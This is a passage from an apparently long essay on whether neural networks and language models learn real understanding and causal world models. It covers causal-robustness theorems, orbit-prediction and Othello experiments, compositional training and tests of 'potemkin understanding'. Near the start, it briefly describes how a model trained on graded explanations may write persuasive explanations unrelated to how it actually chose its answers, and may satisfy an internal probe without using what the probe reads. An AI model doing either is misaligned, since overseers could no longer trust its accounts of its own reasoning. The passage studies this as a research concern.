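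Another reply is that relations between words resemble relations between things. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how language models trained on text represent colour words with how people perceive the colours, and found a significant match. People write about orange in ways that place it between red and yellow, so a system that has never seen colour can still learn some of its structure. Bender and Koller could still ask what ties that structure to colours rather than to something else with the same pattern.

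Training on images gives a model some kind of tie between words and the world. Many current models learn from pictures as well as text, and some from video or robot actions. Searle would object that the pictures are only more symbols, but Bender and Koller's argument doesn't support that objection, because it concerns systems that learn from words alone.

Seeing the world doesn't remove the other two problems, even if real intelligence starts "in the world", as AMI Labs claimed when it launched its website, according to Quartz. The pneumonia network learned only from images and still found a shortcut. A thousand hours of video of smiling joggers would not show whether they smile because they jog. Acting helps more than watching because an agent that acts sets X itself.

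### Scoring a sign of understanding

If these arguments persuade a developer to train for understanding directly, the developer still has to choose some sign of understanding and score that.

A system can learn to give correct explanations without understanding them, even though explanations are the obvious thing to score. The system described earlier, which answers multiplication questions from a table of 100 products, could pass by adding a column of stored explanations. Beside 56, for 7 × 8, the column would say that five eights are 40 and two more eights make 56. The system still couldn't answer or explain 12 × 13, because that product isn't in the table.

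A large model might not store its explanations, but training favours whatever the grader finds convincing, so the model may still learn to choose its answers in one way and to write persuasive explanations in another. Koretz studied schools with a similar problem, where scores on the familiar test rose by more than the children's ability in mathematics did.

Scoring a model's internal activity doesn't avoid the problem. If a developer rewards a network for carrying an internal map of a game board that a probe can read, the network might maintain the map but never use it to choose a move. LeCun's approach has a cruder version of this weakness. A network that gives every video the same internal description can predict the missing description perfectly without learning anything about the videos, so developers have to add safeguards to prevent this.

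Teachers can't observe understanding directly in students either, but they still manage to teach for it. A developer can likewise look for a sign that is easier to produce with understanding than without it. Training a model on the reasons for good conduct is a bet of this kind. In general, the most promising sign is success when conditions change.

### Rewarding success under changed conditions

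Each change of conditions removes only the shortcuts that fail under the new conditions. If the pneumonia network had been trained on images from 50 hospitals and scored by its result at the worst one, recognising the hospital would have helped it much less. In multiplication, one extra question with *a* = 12 rules out every formula with a non-zero *c*, but multiplying the added term by (*a* − 12) gives a new family of wrong formulas that also get that question right.

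A system that knows the cause also has less to relearn. Suppose that exercise does cause cheerfulness, and that a new gym raises the share of people who exercise from 40% to 70%. In the causal model, only that number changes. In the reversed model, which treats cheerfulness as the cause, all three numbers change: the share of people who are cheerful rises from 50% to 62.5%, the share of cheerful people who exercise from 60% to 84%, and the share of other people who exercise from 20% to 47%. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) showed that in two-variable models like these, the causal one adapts much faster when the cause changes.

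Richens and Everitt asked what a system must know if it copes with every change of a certain kind. In their set-up an agent makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and on the state of the world. Its regret is how far the reward it can expect falls short of the best possible. A change consists of altering one or more variables by hand, for example by fixing exercise at "yes", or of choosing at random between such alterations. The agent is told what has changed. The theorem assumes that:

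1. the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward;
2. the best decision depends on conditions, so no single policy is right everywhere;
3. the agent does well under all these changes, to all the variables;
4. the world is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a cause makes no difference to the expected reward.

It concludes that anyone who can see the agent's decisions under all the changes can work out the causes of everything that affects the agent's reward. If the agent is perfect, they can recover the exact causal model. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing from the model.

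The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent wins a prize for guessing correctly whether a person is cheerful, and exercise does cause cheerfulness. Told that the person has been made to exercise, it guesses "cheerful", since the chance is 75%. Now let there be a probability *q* that someone makes the person gloomy instead. The chance of cheerfulness becomes (1 − *q*) × 75%, which falls to 50% when *q* is one third, and a perfect agent switches its guess there. An observer who sees the switch can calculate backwards:

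P(cheerful given do(exercise)) = 50% ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 75%

If cheerfulness had caused exercise, the agent would have switched as soon as *q* rose above zero. We can tell which way the cause runs from the agent's guesses, even though the agent never mentions causes.

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a learned causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce their symptoms. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since extended the result to agents that affect their surroundings.

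The theorem establishes what a robust agent must know, but not whether training will produce one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this, and add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. This supports the targeted view. If the data contain only the survey of 100 people, no training method can guarantee success when a doctor intervenes, however large the network is.

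The theorem also requires success under a huge range of changes. A developer can test only some of them, and success on those is evidence about the rest only if the model handles both in the same way. Richens and Everitt expect that an observer could still recover some causal knowledge from fewer changes, but not the full causal model.

The most basic objection appears in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author argues that the theorem is about behaviour and doesn't show whether the agent uses a causal model inside. An observer chooses some variables, questions the agent, and builds a model from the answers, but the agent may think in different terms. The objection is sound, because an enormous table that listed the right decision for every change would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore can't distinguish Block's machine from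 the fire chief. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments to a different complaint, that real agents aren't told what has changed. He pointed out that coping without being told is harder, so an agent that can do it must know at least as much.

### Rewarding success at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the world the same and gives the agent new goals. Its theorem covers worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent sees everything, the rules don't change, and the agent can reach every state from every other. A goal is a series of steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of steps.

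Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 70% of the time. An observer offers it a choice between two goals, each of which involves 100 pushes. It can press a left button and succeed if the door opens at most *k* times, or press a right button and succeed if it opens more often than that. When *k* is 50, a capable robot presses right, and when *k* is 90 it presses left. It switches near 70, which tells the observer that the door opens about 70% of the time. For goals of depth *n*, and an agent whose success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction *δ*, the error in the recovered probability *P* is no more than

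√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

When *P* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.22 of the truth for goals of depth 11, and within 0.07 for goals of depth 101. In a simulated world of 20 states, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

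Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices need not reveal anything about how likely each outcome is. For example, a robot trying to open a door immediately will push it whether pushing works 70% of the time or 20%. An agent can also do well at most goals without learning about an event that happens once in 10,000 tries, even if that event is the one that matters for safety.

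This theorem also requires less causal knowledge than the earlier one. If an agent always observes exercise and cheerfulness together, it can plan well by knowing how its actions change the pair, without knowing which causes the other. It may need to know the causal direction to adapt to a changed world, but not to pursue a new goal in the same world.

Both sides can claim support from these results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem on general agents to argue for training language models directly to predict how an agent's environment will respond. But if every sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model, developers might get one just by training on enough long and varied goals. Finding out which approach works better requires experiments that change the objective.

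*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance, not success at every goal, and shows that an agent's choices still reveal the approximate effects of its actions. They need not reveal what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose 75% of people are cheerful when made to exercise and 33% are cheerful when prevented from it. Given only these two percentages, anywhere from 11% to 44% of the people who exercised and are cheerful would have been cheerful anyway. An agent could choose perfectly between the two policies for a whole population without knowing where in that range the true figure lies.

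## What decides whether a predictor learns the underlying law

Kepler's laws predicted the planets' positions decades before Newton explained the orbits with his law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn that law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became two tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next tokens.

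The network predicted very well on solar systems that were not in its training data. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts the planet will stay where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### Five laws of gravitation

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

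where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded positions, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and ran a symbolic regression on its answers, which is a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all, and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). A simple method that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

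Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and one as odd as cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)) probably means that no simple formula fitted. The result is therefore good evidence that the network wasn't using Newton's law, but only weak evidence that it was using five other laws.

The comparison method also had an advantage because it was given the planet's mass as an input. The network could not work out that mass from the planet's positions, since a planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so if the force is 4 units at one distance, it must be 1 unit at twice that distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

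They ran a smaller version of the test on three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems, with 10 force values per system, and had to fill in the others. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law was certainly in all three models' training text. But the prompt didn't identify the values as forces. Like the tumour problem without a hint, the test measured whether the models would recognise that a familiar principle applied. Developers have since released much stronger models.

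### Same state, same answer

The force test looks for one particular law. Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on pad 1. It calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves, and researchers train a network on the calls alone. The probe then has four steps:

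1. Toss a coin for each pad to decide whether its label is 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 examples, each a sequence of calls with the label of the pad where the frog ended up.
3. Have the network label new sequences.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.

Suppose the examples label "right, right, left" as 1. Both that sequence and "right, stay" leave the frog on pad 2, so a network that generalises by pad will label "right, stay" as 1 too. The same-state score measures how consistently a network gives the same answer to sequences that end in the same state. The different-state score measures how well it distinguishes sequences that end in different states. Both scores are necessary because a network that answers 1 to everything gets a perfect same-state score but fails on the different-state score. On each, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

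Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello, a two-player board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. The networks trained on lists of moves, and the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. The table includes two designs, the LSTM and Mamba-2, that carry forward a fixed-size summary of the past, whereas a transformer looks back at every earlier token.

| | Lily pads, same state | Lily pads, different state | Othello, same state | Othello, different state |
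|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

After pretraining, all of these networks almost always chose legal moves. But on Othello, pretraining left the transformer's same-state score unchanged and lowered its different-state score.

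Pretraining must still have taught the transformer something useful about the board. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned networks to report which colour had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, and one without pretraining 75.4%. The probe is a harder test, because its labels are arbitrary and the network has to treat the whole board as relevant. Even so, networks with better probe scores also tended to do better at three tasks of the same kind as the disc comparison, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

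Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves were legal. On the row of lily pads, the frog can go left, go right or stay from pads 2, 3 and 4, so a network doesn't need to tell them apart to predict the next call. The Othello scores fit this idea. The transformer's different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

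Grouping by legal moves can also be a stage on the way to a full map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful map inside a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. An earlier study had concluded from the network's errors that its map was incoherent. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations, so when the network mistook one for another, its next turn was usually legal anyway. In a training run that they followed from the start, the network first grouped intersections by their legal turns and later learned to tell them apart. A low different-state score may therefore come from a network that would separate the states with more training.

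### Smoother coordinates and a shorter context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed part of the orbit network's failure on the 7,000 bins. Each bin covers about 2 million kilometres, and bins 3,500 and 3,501 start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn from the data that they are neighbours. Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa's group had released and tried to read each bin's location from its internal representation with a linear formula. The formula's R² was about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When they used the formula to plot a circular orbit, the result was four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter.

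Newton's law depends on distance, and a network with a blurred map can't calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have had a better map in some non-linear form, and its excellent predictions suggest that it had some usable record of position.

They looked for the conditions that produce a good map by training small networks on a simple wave. With *V* bins and an amount *D* of training data, the remaining error in the map was roughly

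1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 ÷ *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies this error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. A developer who doubles the bins therefore needs slightly more than twice the data to keep the map equally good. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, extra data helped less and less.

The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers and score it on the squared distance between its prediction and the true position. Vafa's group had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the poorer results with ordinary numbers to errors that accumulate when the network forecasts many steps ahead. Each prediction becomes input for the next, so small mistakes grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the input positions during training but kept the target exact,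 so the network learned to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every size of data set they tried.

The improved network still didn't calculate forces. It could use up to 100 past positions, and its internal activity encoded the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. Like Kepler, it seemed to fit an ellipse to those positions and continue along it.

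Newton's method needs much less of the past. For a short time step, two positions and the acceleration are enough:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Liu and colleagues used units in which the acceleration at distance 1 is 1, and a time step of 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. Without any force, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, so the planet moves to (0.980, 0.199) instead, which matches the true orbit to three decimal places.

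They therefore trained networks that could see only the last two positions, and looked for both kinds of quantity inside:

| Positions the network can see | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Changing how much of the past the network received as input was enough to turn a Kepler-like predictor into a Newton-like one. But the Kepler-like networks, which fitted ellipses, made more accurate forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between them by prediction error would have kept a Kepler-like network.

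The plain-language summary published with *From Kepler to Newton* says that the helpful assumptions can contain little direct knowledge of the law. This is true of smooth coordinates and noisy inputs, which would suit almost any moving object, but less true of the two-position limit. The researchers chose that limit because they knew the form of Newton's equation. Someone who didn't know it would have to try several limits, and a longer one would give lower prediction errors.

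Two positions were also enough only because every sun in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass. A heavier sun bends a planet's path more, and two points can't show how much a path bends. The suns in Vafa's data ranged from half to five times the mass of ours, so a network trained on it would need at least a third position.

Finally, the two groups measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be calculated from a network's activity with a simple formula. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use the force in a new task, which it might not do even if the force can be calculated from its activity.

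Earlier researchers had built more of the answer into their model. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues designed a network around Newton's laws of motion, trained it on orbits, and recovered the law of gravitation.

### Hiding the steps in between

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, kept the training paths the same and changed the information about them that the network received. Their smallest example works like a dial with four positions, 0 to 3. The action R moves the dial forward by one and L moves it back by one, wrapping around between 3 and 0. With two actions and four positions, there are eight facts about where an action leads. Suppose the training data contain every fact except that R leads from 1 to 2.

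The data include the fact that L leads from 2 to 1, so a learner that knows L and R undo each other can infer the missing fact, that R leads from 1 to 2. The loss doesn't require this inference, because it covers only the other seven facts.

Take a training path that starts at 3, goes to 2 with L, and returns to 3 with R. In ordinary next-state training, the network has two predictions to make:

- from "3, L", predict 2;
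- from "3, L, 2, R", predict 3.

It can make the second prediction from the last two items alone, by looking up where R leads from 2. Detkov and Thomson's alternative, which they call compositional training, leaves the intermediate state out of the input:

- from "3, L", predict 2;
- from "3, L, R", predict 3.

Now the network has to work out for itself where L led, or learn that L followed by R returns to the start.

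For the main experiments they used 1,024 states and drew the actions at random, so the states' numbering gave no clues. They trained small networks on 95% of the facts and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the training data and one general rule. In some worlds the rule was that two actions undo each other, and in others that their order makes no difference. In a third kind, one action had the same effect as two others in succession, as "grandparent" means a parent's parent.

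The networks could fit the training facts with either kind of training. On the held-out facts, networks given next-state training performed at chance, about 0.1% with 1,024 states, while those given compositional training averaged 96%. The contrast appeared in transformers, recurrent networks and state-space networks, which have quite different designs. In the worlds where two actions undo each other, next-state training stayed at chance even in tests with up to 17 times as many parameters, eight times as many states and twice as many steps.

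After next-state training, 64% of the network's wrong answers were the state that a different action would have led to, as if L and R led to the same state. Nearly every fact in the training data contradicted this.

Compositional training took a long time to improve results on held-out facts. On the undoing rule, a transformer had learned all the training facts after 1,200 steps but didn't get half of the held-out ones right until about 16,000. The harder exercise still produced better results on new problems, as it did for the students who practised their volume formulas in mixed order.

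### How far the consequences reach

Some facts follow from the training data only through other facts that the network must infer first. Suppose the order of two actions, F and R, makes no difference. From state 1, F leads to 0 and R leads to 3, and from 0, R leads to 2. Going F then R from 1 ends at 2, so going R then F must end there too, which means that F leads from 3 to 2. This takes one round of inference. If R also leads from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 5, then F must lead from 5 to 4. This takes two rounds, because the network must first infer that F leads from 3 to 2.

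After compositional training on paths of two actions, a transformer got 95% of the one-round facts right, 49% of the two-round facts, 15% of the three-round facts and 5% of the four-round facts. Beyond four rounds, it was at chance. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy on the two-round facts to 95%, but accuracy on the deepest facts levelled off at roughly 20%. A student who drew only the immediate consequences of a principle would seem to have a weak grasp of it, and Detkov and Thomson accept that the networks' inference remains shallow.

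The networks also failed to learn one simple kind of rule, that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start. If three presses of a button complete a cycle, and the button leads from 0 to 5 and from 5 to 9, then it must lead from 9 to 0. Detkov and Thomson tried cycles of three, four and five presses, with training paths of up to eight actions. Every network stayed at chance, even when the paths were long enough to contain whole cycles. So hiding the intermediate states does not teach networks every kind of rule, and nobody has explained why it works for some and not others.

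### Rooms and family trees

Detkov and Thomson then repeated the comparison with images. A simulated agent moved around a virtual environment, and a transformer had to predict what it would see next. Stepping left then right usually brings the agent back to where it started, and stepping forward then right usually leads to the same place as stepping right then forward. Collisions with objects break these rules about a fifth of the time.

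| | Undoing a step | Changing the order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the pixels, with no learning | 41% | 44% |
| Intermediate images shown | 50% | 51% |
| Intermediate images hidden | 83% | 93% |

The result in the middle row is only slightly better than shifting the picture sideways. Having the networks predict the agent's location instead of an image removed any help from visual similarity. On that task, networks trained with the intermediate steps visible fell to chance, while those trained with the steps hidden scored 94% and 98%.

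They also fine-tuned pretrained language models, with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, on relations between 512 people from the database Wikidata, who were given new names. One version of the text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The researchers then tested the models on relations that followed from the text but did not appear in it. The models got about 1% right when the text named the middle person. When it didn't, they got 73% of the grandparents right and 45% of the questions about who preceded or succeeded whom.

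The grandparent figure partly reflects an easier task, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" is very close to "Dana's grandparent is Vera". In the artificial world with 1,024 states, removing such near-answers from the training paths lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, still far above chance. Neither version of the training taught the models to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines". This seems to be because a parent can have several children. In artificial family trees, compositional training reached 99% accuracy when every parent had one child, 63% when one parent in ten had a second, and 3% or less when at least three-quarters did.

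A model that answers in both directions may not have a single fact that it can use either way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied other changes to the training objective that help models reverse a relation. Evidence from the models' internals suggested that they stored the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. That explanation doesn't account for Detkov and Thomson's held-out facts, which the models were never trained on in the direction tested, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a single stored fact from success at reversal.

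### Predicting further ahead

Another way to make prediction harder is to have the network predict several tokens at once. A puzzle called the path-star graph shows why this might help. Several arms of equal length extend from a centre. The network receives a jumbled list of the links and has to write out the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step, choosing the right arm, is hard. In ordinary training the input includes the correct earlier steps, so the network can find each later step by looking up the latest point in the list. It learns to do that but guesses the first step, so with five arms it chooses correctly a fifth of the time.

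Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, compared several objectives on this puzzle and others. In their method, NextLat, a transformer predicts the next token, and a small helper network learns to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if both predictions are perfect, each internal state must be a belief state, like the observer's belief about which coin the dealer is using. Next-token training alone doesn't guarantee this in a transformer, which can always look back at earlier tokens. NextLat is similar to LeCun's proposal to predict internal descriptions.

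Networks trained with NextLat solved nearly all the path-star puzzles, including sizes on which multi-token prediction failed. The researchers also tested networks on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 can be combined to make 24: 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Networks trained to predict the next token solved 33% of these problems. With a horizon of eight, multi-token prediction raised that to 57% and NextLat to 59%. With a horizon of one, multi-token prediction reached 39% and NextLat 55%.

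The benefit almost disappeared on ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The average score on eight benchmarks was 58.8% with next-token prediction and 59.2% with the better version of NextLat, and NextLat's perplexity on similar text was slightly worse. Either these benchmarks contain few problems on which a short-sighted predictor does badly, or ordinary text already provides most of what NextLat adds.

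Training a network to predict further ahead can also teach it things that aren't true. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, a very simple model trained to predict two steps ahead strengthened the link from A to D, although no road connects them. In larger networks trained on street maps, predicting four tokens ahead made illegal shortcuts about six times as likely. They remained rare, at about one in 7,500, but a single illegal turn makes a whole route invalid. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to match its own later internal states. On taxi routes with occasional forced detours, the share of valid journeys rose from 69% with next-token prediction to 72% with eight-token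 prediction and 73% with their correction.

### Emergence that someone arranged

Liu and colleagues trained their Newton-like networks only to predict positions, and Detkov and Thomson trained theirs only to predict states. Neither group rewarded its networks for stating a law, calculating a force or explaining an answer. Both results are therefore evidence for the view that understanding emerges from prediction.

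But the default setups failed, and it isn't clear that more training on the same task would have fixed them. The networks improved when researchers changed the format of the data, how far the context extended or the difficulty of the prediction, usually with the missing rule in mind. Defenders of the targeted view recommend this kind of change. The two positions are compatible because one is about what developers score and the other is about their other training choices, so a developer can aim for understanding while scoring only prediction.

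The comparisons so far suggest that training data matter most. Beckmann and colleagues compared two taxi networks of the same size, one trained on routes close to the shortest and the other on random walks through the city. They could reliably read the taxi's location from the random-walk network at 99.6% of intersections and from the other at 17%. When forced off course, the random-walk network completed 63% of its journeys and the other 0.2%. In a different pair of equal-sized networks, both trained on random walks, adding NextLat's objective raised the share of journeys completed only from 77.5% to 78.5%, though it improved the record of which streets connect which intersections.

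Architecture matters too, but no single design is best. The LSTM did much better than the transformer with the lily pads, where a network needs only a running summary. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that larger networks with running summaries matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks but couldn't reliably retrieve a birth year from a context of only 500 tokens. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), choosing an architecture or training method to suit a data set still relies largely on trial and error.

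Trial and error works only if developers can tell when they have succeeded, and they can't tell from the training score. Detkov and Thomson's networks fitted the training facts with both methods, and Liu and colleagues' Kepler-like networks had the lower prediction error. The researchers could recognise the better network because they already knew the law. A scientist who hopes a network will discover an unknown law can't check it that way. Vafa told MIT he hopes that if methods succeed on problems with known answers, scientists can place some trust in them when the answer is unknown.

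Defenders of emergence could reply that ordinary text already omits many intermediate steps. A sentence such as "Dana inherited the house from her grandmother" doesn't mention the parent in between, and a detective story leaves out most of the reasoning that leads to the culprit. A language model may therefore get much of Detkov and Thomson's treatment without anyone planning it. This could plausibly explain how models learn widely used relations. But the models in the Wikidata experiment had already been pretrained and still failed to draw conclusions from new facts when the fine-tuning text spelled out every step.

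### From small networks to large ones

Most of these networks were thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, and they learned about worlds with a few fixed rules. The best evidence that such experiments carry over comes from Allen-Zhu, who took predictions from networks with under 100 million parameters and tested them on larger ones. The 64 test runs used models with up to 8 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens of training text, and the predictions about architecture largely held. For example, networks in the small experiments had done better with a lightweight connection that mixes each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. At 8 billion parameters, transformers with this connection reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with about 30% less training text. The larger runs cost about $100,000 each, and some differences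 between architectures had been clearer in the small experiments.

Allen-Zhu also found a weakness like the ones in the artificial worlds. The models read the birth years of three people, then three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. They then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the statements were mixed into 500 tokens of other text.

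Larger models are better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports tests with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right. A failure in an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about what the largest models can do.

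Size may be only part of the explanation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without written reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Real facts appear many times and in many contexts during pretraining, which may make them easier for a model to use as intermediate steps. If so, how a fact appears in training matters for large models too, as it did for the small networks.

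Large models also have two resources that the small ones lacked. They can write out intermediate steps when they answer, which breaks a long inference into short ones. Their training text also contains Newton's law and centuries of explanation and worked examples, while the orbit networks were trained only on positions. The orbit experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a language model understands gravitation. They are more informative about a network trained directly on measurements of proteins, weather or cells, where the law may not be written down in the data.

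## Tests that claim to detect comprehension in models

Vafa and colleagues could check their orbit network against Newton's law because the law is a short formula. Nobody has a formula like that for the sonnet or the sunk cost fallacy, so researchers who want to know whether a language model understands these concepts have to find questions that it couldn't answer correctly without understanding them.

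### Defining a concept and then using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reason exams work for people. People who misunderstand something usually have a specific wrong idea. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get one haiku after another wrong in the same way. Only a few such wrong ideas are common, so an examiner can catch them with a few questions.

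Formally, an interpretation of "haiku" is a function *f* that labels every text 1 if it counts as a haiku and 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *g*, is correct, and people hold only a limited number of others. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every interpretation *f* that people hold,

if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *g*

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: correctly, as a poem with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or as any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because only people with the correct interpretation will reject it. Now suppose a model labels every poem correctly except that it also rejects any haiku about rain. It rejects the 5-8-5 poem and passes the exam, which doesn't test for the model's mistake because no person makes it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding,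 after the fake villages that supposedly hid poverty behind painted fronts. An exam for people is a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked the models to define each concept, and the definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they then checked whether it could use the concept.

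| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill in the missing part of a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is the share of wrong answers, doubled so that guessing gives a rate of 1. Classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

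The test's weak point is its assumption that people who can define a concept can use it. Many physics students who can recite Newton's third law still think a truck pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group and relied on examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Those examples are persuasive, but they don't show how many of the 27% a student with a good definition would also have got wrong. Some of the marking is also open to dispute. Behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts for psychological biases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy.

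The researchers considered the objection that a proper keystone set would contain more than a definition. They simulated larger sets by adding several classification questions, and reported only modest gains. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time answers ten in a row correctly about 60% of the time, so this standard makes small error rates look like widespread misunderstanding.

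Another of their experiments doesn't depend on any assumption about people. They asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't an example, and then asked in a separate conversation whether it was one. A model that consistently misunderstood slant rhyme would still give matching answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. These errors don't form the pattern that Queloz and Beckmann take as a sign of understanding. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, contradicted themselves only about 2% of the time.

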